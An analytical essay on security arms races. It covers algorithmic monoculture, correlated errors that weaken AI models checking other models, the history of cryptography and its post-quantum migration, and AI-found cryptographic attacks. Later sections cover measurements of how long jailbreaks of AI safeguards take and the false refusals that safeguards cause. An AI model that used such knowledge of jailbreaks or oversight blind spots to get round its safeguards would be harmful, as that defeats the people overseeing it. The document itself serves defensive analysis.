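Economists' and computer scientists' concern with monoculture began in a setting without attackers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) considered employers who rank job applicants either by a shared algorithm or by their own judgement. Each employer may do better with the algorithm, because it is more accurate than one person. But if all employers use it, they all make the same mistakes, and no employer is left to recognise an excellent applicant whom the algorithm underrates. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result as lower overall welfare than with less accurate but independent evaluators.

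Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure the effect. If three lenders each independently reject 20 per cent of applicants, 0.8 per cent of applicants are rejected by all three. If the lenders use the same algorithm, they all reject the same 20 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues called the excess *outcome homogenization* and suggested that it increases when firms build their systems from shared components, such as the same training data or base model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes their results as supporting this suggestion.

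*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same effect in language models by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models agreed more often than chance predicts, especially if they shared a developer or underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure, so replacing one model with another may provide less protection as models improve.

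These measurements depend heavily on what counts as independent, as Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models each get 30 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 per cent. But if half of the questions are hard, so that each model fails on 55 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, both will be wrong on about 15 per cent even if their errors are otherwise independent. Jo finds that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline or different models and questions.

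This objection matters less than it seems to in a security contest. Anyone judging whether two models are unduly alike should allow for hard questions, but an attacker has no reason to, because she chooses the questions. If every model fails on the same hard inputs, she will use those inputs, whether the failures come from shared training data or from the difficulty of the inputs.

Philosophical criticism of the idea has a similar limit. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose and that a quick analogy with farming is unconvincing. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this is not a hostile view. They doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and they think that concerns about people's control over their own lives count both for and against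 it. But they are writing about decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, where the main worry is unfairness, so their conclusion does not show that uniformity is harmless when an attacker is searching for a shared mistake.

### Overseers built from the model they check

Firms increasingly use one AI model to check another's work because people cannot read all of it, but the check is weaker when the two models tend to make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the extreme case, in which one kind of model writes, defends and tests a program. Any flaw in the models' shared blind spot gets into the program, and neither the defender nor the tests catch it.

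Suppose a model puts a flaw into 10 per cent of the programs it writes, and a reviewer normally catches 90 per cent of flaws. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of programs go out with a flaw. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the writer, and 30 per cent of the writer's flaws fall in a blind spot they share, 3.7 per cent go out with a flaw. Adding a second copy as a reviewer lowers this only to about 3.1 per cent, whereas adding a second independent reviewer would lower the 1 per cent to 0.1.

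A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If it catches only 80 per cent of flaws but shares no blind spots with the writer, 2 per cent of programs get through with a flaw, fewer than with the stronger copy. Using both reviewers lowers this to about 0.7 per cent. The 30 per cent is only an assumption, and the findings on accurate models suggest that a reviewer with no shared blind spots may be hard to find.

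### What diversity costs

Diversity can increase losses if it means replacing the best design with worse ones. Suppose the 100 firms use four designs instead of one, and each gets less care than a single design would, so that attackers have a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw in each design every year instead of 10. The average number of firms hit doubles to 20. If damage grows with the square of the number hit, the four designs are still slightly better than the one, but at 24 per cent they become worse. If losses simply add up across firms, any increase in the chance of a flaw makes diversity worse than uniformity.

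Using several AI models can be less safe than using one if that one is much harder to attack than the rest. A firm that spreads its customers' requests over three models sends some of them to the weakest, and an attacker who can choose which model she talks to will choose that one. Each additional model or program also has its own flaws to find and updates to install, so a firm with a fixed number of experts has less of their time for each.

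Diversity helps most where an attack has to get past all of the different parts, as in *N-Variant Systems* or a review by an unrelated model, and least where getting past any one of them is enough. Requiring every part to approve also causes more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound programs, together they may reject nearly 10 per cent, and someone has to check every rejected program.

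## Why did cryptography favour defenders, and can other fields copy it?

Cryptography, the design of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, is the part of security where defenders have come closest to a settled win. A spam filter that nobody updates soon misses new kinds of spam. But a file encrypted in 2001 with the cipher that the US government adopted that year is still unreadable without the key, although researchers have been attacking that cipher ever since.

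### Centuries of broken ciphers

The simplest ciphers replace each letter with another. There are about $4\times10^{26}$ ways to do this, far too many to try by hand. In ninth-century Baghdad, the scholar al-Kindi explained how to break these ciphers without trying them all. Some letters are more common than others, so a reader who counts the symbols in a long message can guess which one stands for "e". Cipher makers responded by switching between several alphabets within one message. People called one such cipher indecipherable for about three centuries, until the Prussian officer Friedrich Kasiski published a general method of breaking it in 1863.

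The German military's Enigma machine, which changed alphabets with every letter, had more than 150 quintillion ($1.5\times10^{20}$) possible settings, according to ZME Science's *AI Would Obliterate the Enigma Code in Minutes*. Polish mathematicians, and then Alan Turing and his colleagues in Britain, broke it by exploiting its design. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so a codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could rule out many possible positions for it. Machines then searched the remaining settings.

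This long contest looks like a chase, since each new cipher worked until someone understood it, and the old ones did not come back into use. Having many possible keys did not protect a cipher if its structure gave the attacker a shortcut.

### Rules for making a cipher that lasts

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army cannot hide a design that thousands of its soldiers use, and replacing the design takes years, but the army can change the key every day.

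Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, gave the subject a theory in 1949. He defined *perfect secrecy* as the case in which intercepting a message teaches the enemy nothing about its content. If $M$ is the message and $C$ the encrypted text, then for every possible $m$ and $c$

$$P(M=m \mid C=c)=P(M=m)$$

The *one-time pad* achieves perfect secrecy by combining each letter of the message with a random letter of the key and never using that part of the key again. Every message of the same length is then equally consistent with what the enemy sees, so no amount of computing can reveal which one was sent. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages. Two people must therefore share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined, which is seldom practical.

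He also worked out why the old ciphers failed. A choice among $4\times10^{26}$ keys amounts to about 88 bits, and ordinary English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. After roughly 28 letters ($88/3.2$), usually only one key produces readable text. Practical ciphers therefore rely on making that key too much work to find.

Designers began to publish their ciphers and invite attacks. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public design with a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys one after another. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had meanwhile opened an international competition for a replacement. Fifteen teams submitted designs and spent several years trying to break one another's ciphers. The winner, by the Belgians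 Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

Cryptographers also learned to prove things about some ciphers. They first state security as a game. The attacker chooses two messages, the defender tosses a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker must say which. The attacker's *advantage* is

$$\left|P(\text{correct guess})-\tfrac12\right|$$

and a cipher is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing can raise this noticeably above zero. A proof then shows how to turn any program that wins the game into a program that solves a famous hard problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. An attacker who breaks the cipher must have done what generations of mathematicians could not. But the proof depends on the problem really being hard, which nobody has proved for any problem of this kind. AES has no such proof at all,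 so confidence in it rests on the failure of many expert attacks.

### A gap that widens with every bit

Suppose an attacker can test $10^{18}$ keys a second. This is generous, since the fastest supercomputers perform roughly that many arithmetic operations a second and testing one key takes many operations.

| Key length | Time to try every key | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits (DES) | 0.07 seconds | 16 rounds of an older cipher |
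| 128 bits (AES) | $1.1\times10^{13}$ years | 10 rounds of scrambling |
| 192 bits (AES) | $2\times10^{32}$ years | 12 rounds |
| 256 bits (AES) | $3.7\times10^{51}$ years | 14 rounds |

Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Moving from 128 to 256 bits gives the user about 40 per cent more work and multiplies the attacker's by $2^{128}$. If computers became twice as fast every two years, it would be about 87 years before an attacker could try all the 128-bit keys within a year. Reaching the same point for 256-bit keys would take another 256 years.

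The Red Queen model fits cryptography poorly because faster computers help the defender more than the attacker. When a weevil's snout grows by a millimetre, the camellia needs about a millimetre more rind, so the burden on both sides rises together. In cryptography, a thousandfold speedup lets an attacker search keys only ten bits longer in the same time, while the user needs only a small part of that speedup to add 128 bits.

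The defender's advantage is smaller for public-key methods, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. RSA, the best known, depends on the difficulty of factoring, and mathematicians have found factoring methods much faster than trying every possibility. NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 128-bit AES key, and a 15,360-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 256-bit AES key. The work in RSA's slowest step grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so this increase in strength requires about 125 times as much work from the user, compared with 1.4 times for AES. Elliptic-curve methods need only double their key length for the same increase in strength.

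### Attackers go round the cipher

"Attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even bad cryptography", an expert said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. They have easier ways in. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in Debian Linux left its key generator with only 32,768 possible keys of each type, so an attacker could list them all, however strong the cipher was. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. Spyware on a phone reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions an IBM finding that most data breaches come from human error.

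The defenders' win covers only one route of attack. Encryption has probably prevented a great deal of crime by making intercepted card numbers useless, but thieves can still trick customers or break into shops' computers. The contest continues there, and the number of successful thefts may not have fallen. Good ciphers still make the contest smaller, because a firm no longer has to guard every cable that carries its messages.

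### Schemes that fell

Some designs have failed outright. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short code, and software makers sign the code to vouch for the file. If an attacker finds two files with the same code, called a *collision*, and one is harmless and the other malicious, they can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the malicious one. Finding a collision in an $n$-bit code by chance should take about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, so it should have taken about $2^{64}$ attempts for MD5, which produces 128-bit codes, and $2^{80}$ for SHA-1, which produces 160-bit codes.

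Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced MD5 collisions in 2004. The Flame spying software, discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a genuine Microsoft update. Wang's group showed in 2005 that finding a SHA-1 collision should take about $2^{69}$ attempts, and in 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, made two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash in about $2^{63}$. Defenders had 12 years' warning, which was long enough to replace SHA-1 in most places where a collision would have mattered.

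In 2022, with almost no warning, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for cryptographic methods that would resist quantum computers. The attack took under an hour on one ordinary computer, according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*. It used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 in work unrelated to cryptography, so the weakness could have been found earlier.

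MD5 and SHA-1 were widely used standards, but SIKE never became one. NIST's competition did its job in that SIKE was broken before anyone depended on it. Still, all three cases show that the figures in the table are upper limits on an attacker's work, and that a new idea can lower them by any amount.

### The quantum threat

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found an attack that would remove the advantage that longer keys give defenders in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody can yet run it at full scale. It needs a quantum computer, which stores information in *qubits* that can hold combinations of 0 and 1. The algorithm would find a hidden repeating pattern in the arithmetic behind both systems, which reveals the key. The attacker's work would grow with roughly the cube of the key length, as the user's does, so doubling an RSA key would make both sides' work about eight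 times larger.

Ciphers like AES are in much less danger. The best quantum method, Grover's algorithm, needs only the square root of the usual number of guesses, or about $2^{64}$ for AES-128. But it has to make them one after another, as *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) explains. At a microsecond each, they would take about 585,000 years. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

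How soon RSA and elliptic curves can be broken depends on how many qubits an attack needs. Real qubits make errors, so a machine must combine many *physical* qubits into each reliable *logical* one. In 2019 the estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) cut it to below one million. *Pinnacle*, a 2026 design, needs fewer than 100,000, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 cat qubits, which suppress one kind of error. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) also cites a California Institute of Technology design that would use as few as 10,000 atoms as qubits. For 256-bit elliptic curves, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush and colleagues, 2026) estimates fewer than 500,000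 physical qubits.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | several days |
| *Pinnacle*, 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | under 500,000 | minutes |

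The rows are not strictly comparable. Babbush and colleagues point out that *Pinnacle* requires each qubit to connect to ten others, including some that are not its neighbours, which may be harder to build than a larger, simpler machine. Existing machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experiments have demonstrated at most about a hundred logical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take at least 1,200 logical qubits.

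Better algorithms account for much of the fall, so attackers can gain ground without anyone building a better machine, and defenders who watch only the hardware will underestimate the danger. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he still recommends replacing the vulnerable methods on the schedule that NIST drafted, because he wants "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

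### The move to new standards

Defenders also have to act early because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a quantum computer exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already doing this, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the problem as an inequality. If $x$ is the number of years for which the data must stay secret, $y$ the years that migration takes, and $z$ the years until a capable machine exists, the defender is in trouble when

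$$x+y>z$$

If a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems, it should already worry about a quantum computer that can break its encryption arriving in 24 years. Digital signatures are less urgent because attackers cannot forge them until they have the machine.

NIST issued its first three *post-quantum* standards in August 2024 (FedScoop, *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*). They run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum ones. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a shared key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA both sign documents, but SLH-DSA uses different mathematics in case ML-DSA fails. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, current US rules require federal agencies to protect key agreement on their most important systems by the end of 2030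 and signatures by the end of 2031, and the remaining systems should follow by 2035. The British timetable also ends in 2035.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A simplified version of the problem behind ML-KEM, called *learning with errors*, is to find the secret list of numbers $s$ from

$$b=As+e \pmod q$$

where everyone can see $A$ and $b$, the errors $e$ are small, and all arithmetic wraps round at $q$. Without the errors, school algebra would give the answer. To save space, ML-KEM builds $A$ from blocks with a repeating pattern, each of which 256 numbers can describe. Cryptographers have long wondered whether this pattern, or structure, would help an attacker.

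### Has AI mathematics weakened anything in use?

AI systems began to contribute original attacks in 2026, and in July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found two. The first recovers keys in HAWK, a signature scheme in another NIST competition. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, while the model found the attack in 60 hours for about \$100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June, and Qtonic Quantum reports that the scheme was withdrawn 17 hours after public disclosure. The second attack works on AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten, and improves on the best earlier ones by a factor of 200 to 800. It still requires the victim to encrypt about $2^{105}$ blocks of the attacker's choosing, which is more data than anyone could store.

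In November Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with researchers in California and France, had made one method of forging signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys 1,600 times faster. The Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) explains that the attacker must control at least about half of the signed block, and that the result does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or longer. Standards bodies had already retired the shorter keys.

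The most important result concerns the new standards. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits the structure in these lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ignoring smaller factors, the running time for blocks of size $n$, with $k$ of them along each side of $A$, is

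$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some fixed polynomial in $k$. As $n$ grows, this rises far more slowly than the exponential cost of earlier attacks. But the standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain strength by increasing $k$, which the formula punishes heavily. CIRG estimates that even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which is much worse for the attacker than the methods she already has.

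A rough calculation suggests how much room is left for improvement. If $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ equals $c$ and the logarithm has base 2, the cost at $n=256$ is $2^{64c}$. A cost of $2^{1000}$ corresponds to a $c$ of about 16, and an attack would need a $c$ of about 2 to compete with a search for a 128-bit key. CIRG expects improvements but leaves open whether they will matter in practice. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic calls the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available but says it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Three companion papers raised its confidence in lattices without the pattern.

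Other results support the same conclusion, but none extends to a deployed scheme. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and an amount of computation that grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. ChatGPT found a quantum algorithm for a related problem, but it needs more input samples than learning with errors is known to supply, so *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) does not claim an attack on learning with errors.

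The public evidence therefore shows no practical break of a deployed scheme with a recommended key length. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts agree. However, on 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes. They may have meant old key lengths or something unpublished, and outsiders cannot check.

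Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem that public-key methods could use. People could then still use ciphers like AES, but would have to share their keys beforehand.

CIRG recommends continuing the migration, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace one scheme with another. It also encourages *hybrids*, which combine schemes from different branches of mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. This kind of diversity works best, as with the program variants in the previous section. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued in June for keeping hybrids, and quoted the original designers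 of ML-KEM, who wrote that the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure. That is still true at the sizes in use, but no longer at very large ones.

### What the win depended on

Four conditions seem to explain why cryptographers could escape the old cycle when spam filterers could not.

- An exact definition of security. The guessing game fixes what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Nobody has such a definition of spam, because one person's junk is another's bargain, or of a harmful request to an AI system, which a later section discusses.
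- A cost gap that grows. The defender can turn up one number, the key length, and raise the attacker's cost far faster than her own.
- A small secret. Everything the user must hide fits into 16 or 32 bytes. Replacing it costs almost nothing and wipes out whatever the attacker had learned about the old one. A firm that sells malware detectors has to hand each customer, and so each attacker, a copy of most of what it knows.
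- Open testing of a fixed target. AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence for it. A malware detector changes constantly, and last year's tests are weak evidence about this year's version.

SIKE met the first, third and fourth conditions, at least for some years, but failed because the gap between the work of using it and the work of breaking it did not exist. That gap is the only condition nobody can verify in advance, except for the one-time pad. HAWK also shows that years of open testing provide less assurance than they seemed to if a new kind of tester can find in 60 hours what people had missed.

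Defenders have probably won for good with AES, in the practical sense that users can stop adapting and attackers still cannot catch up. Public-key cryptography is more like a very slow chase, in which a design lasts for decades and defenders must keep a replacement ready. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes cryptography as a field that plans for its own obsolescence.

### Designing out whole kinds of flaw

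Ordinary software lacks most of these conditions. A browser has no key length to increase, and "does what its users want and nothing else" is not an exact definition. But programmers can define some kinds of failure exactly and then make them impossible.

*Memory-safe* programming languages, such as Rust, prevent buffer overflows and similar errors. They check every use of memory, either when the program is built or when it runs, and stop any access that goes out of bounds. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Google reported that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's security flaws in six years. Its programmers had mostly left the old code alone and written new code in safe languages. Wherever safe code runs, defenders have a lasting win over this kind of attack, but not over other flaws, such as one that shows a customer someone else's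 bank statement.

In *formal verification*, a programmer writes down precisely what a program should do and proves mathematically that it always does so, with a computer checking each step. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of a browser, would take about 46,000 person-years. AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce this work, and a computer can check their proofs as easily as a person's.

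The harder part is stating what to prove. A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, and it holds only if the hardware and other surrounding parts work as assumed. Knodel makes a similar point about mathematics, warning that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications that people attribute to it. Verification therefore suits small components with a clear job, such as the code that runs a cipher or keeps two programs apart. A firm that puts such a component between its customers' data and the rest of its software gains something like cryptography's advantage at that one boundary.

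### Could defenders run out of flaws to fix?

In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put forward a different hope, that AI will find flaws faster than programmers create them, until none are left. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Claude model had led to 22 security fixes in one release of Firefox and that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in a release soon afterwards. In all of April, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that it had seen no bug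 that an elite human researcher could not have found.

Long before AI was involved, researchers disagreed about whether searching for security flaws makes them scarcer. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) found little sign that it did, even after years of searching. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) found that the oldest code in the OpenBSD operating system yielded fewer flaws over time.

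Even if the old flaws run out, new code brings more. Suppose that programmers add $a$ flaws a month and defenders find and fix a share $r$ of the existing ones. The number left in the program settles at

$$F=\frac ar$$

If 20 new flaws appear each month and defenders fix 5 per cent of the existing ones, the total settles at 400. If AI raises the share fixed each month to 50 per cent, the total settles at 40. An attacker needs only one flaw. If she has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding each one, her chance of finding at least one is 99.97 per cent when there are 400 and 55 per cent when there are 40.

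If the attacker also improves tenfold, she has a 20 per cent chance of finding each flaw. With 40 flaws left, she succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, so the defenders' clean-up has gained them nothing. An equal speedup favours the defender in cryptography, but here, as in the exposure model, only the ratio between the two sides matters, unless the defenders get so far ahead that almost no flaws remain. With one flaw left, the same attacker would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

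Defenders can get that far ahead by searching every change for flaws before releasing it. They see the new code first, and if their tools are as good as anyone's, an attacker who runs the same search later will find little. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many organisations cannot, as the figures on patching showed. Owners of old routers, factory controllers and medical devices may never receive a patch, so the same search gives attackers a list of flaws that will stay open.

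"All the flaws" also means all those the current searcher can find. The jump from 22 fixes to 271 in a few weeks may partly reflect a wider search, but it suggests that a better model finds flaws an earlier one missed. Each new model could then reopen the contest, and whoever gets it first has the advantage. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by initially restricting Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, including Mozilla. The UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own.

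## How has the contest over AI safeguards gone so far?

A *safeguard* here means any measure people take to keep an AI system from causing harm. One kind is restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use the models. They test new models in a *sandbox*, a closed-off set of computers from which software should not be able to reach the outside world.

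Three separate contests have developed around these safeguards. In the first, outsiders try to get forbidden help from a model. In the second, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an *AI agent* (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser) follows them while working for somebody else. In the third, which has no outside attacker, a developer tries to limit behaviour that its own training produced.

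### Ten years of broken image defences

People were defeating AI defences well before chatbots became common. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make a program mislabel them. Researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers soon defeated most of them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. Florian Tramèr and his colleagues defeated thirteen more in 2020.

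The contest so far has been more a matter of people repeatedly overrating new defences than of two sides adapting to each other. Attackers hardly had to change, because they used *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, while many inventors had tested their defences only against attacks designed without regard to them. By 2020 inventors were trying adaptive attacks too, but not hard enough.

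One method that did hold up was training the program on attacked pictures. On a standard collection of small images, the best programs labelled about 45 per cent of attacked pictures correctly in 2018 and a little over 70 per cent in 2024, though this training usually made them somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. The limit on how much an attacker could alter a picture stayed the same throughout, so these results show only the defenders' side of an arms race.

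In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks also beat most of the published language-model defences they tested.

### How long does a jailbreak take?

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a *universal* jailbreak works across many such requests. The fullest public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

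AISI compared the safeguards of two leading AI systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the older system. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

That 40-fold rise partly reflects how well the second developer had blocked attacks that were already public. The 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else had spent discovering the weakness, whereas the seven hours include the work of inventing a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that getting a model to comply does not necessarily create a danger, because the answer may be wrong or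 of no use to a novice.

Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Some recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods. AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort their developers put into defences.

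AISI's later results do not continue the upward trend. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

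If expert time had kept growing 40-fold every six months, it would have risen from seven hours to 280 after half a year and more than 11,000 after a year. The later test took six hours of expert time, far less than either figure. But that test concerned hacking and the earlier one biology, so the two results don't show that expert time fell.

Expert hours also depend on who the experts are. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some of its defences so that the testers could examine the others separately. Ordinary attackers have none of this access, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, but there are many more attackers than testers.

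In a public challenge Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a demonstration system. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. That is about 925 hours per success, more than a hundred times AISI's seven hours. Much of the gap presumably comes from the attackers' skill and inside knowledge, though the systems also differed.

### What stronger safeguards cost

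Developers can always make a model safer by having it refuse more, so a measure of its strength means little without the number of harmless requests it refuses. Anthropic reported both for its *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate models that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but they also raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

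An improved version followed in January 2026. By Anthropic's own measurements, it needed about 1 per cent more computing and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. A service handling 100 million requests a day would wrongly refuse roughly 50,000 of them, compared with an extra 380,000 under the earlier version.

They also come from a subject that suits filtering. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, whereas a programmer fixing a security flaw may ask the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it. AISI also thinks safeguards are easier to build where there are few harmless uses. OpenAI deals with the overlap between harmless and harmful requests partly by considering who the user is. It planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests only to a small group of separately approved customers.

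Searching for weaknesses costs money too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. At a rental price of one or two dollars an hour, the search would cost around \$1 million, a small sum for OpenAI but a large one for most attackers.

Monitoring trades off against privacy, since a developer that keeps no record of conversations is less likely to notice a patient attacker. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for business customers that is meant to provide automated monitoring without keeping any of their data.

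Money spent on protecting one model doesn't automatically protect its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in November, states that the company adjusted what the model refuses "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The system card also calls the safeguards OpenAI's strongest yet. Both statements can be true, because the outer layers of filtering and monitoring may have improved while the model itself became easier to jailbreak.

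### Which mode do jailbreaks resemble?

The rise in expert hours would fit an arms race if it continued. Jailbreaks that circulate until a developer blocks them look more like a chase. There may also be some fluctuation, given the regressions in GPT-6.2, since old attacks may work again on a model that has lost part of its resistance. Similarly, old spam could get past SpamAssassin after its developers dropped old rules.

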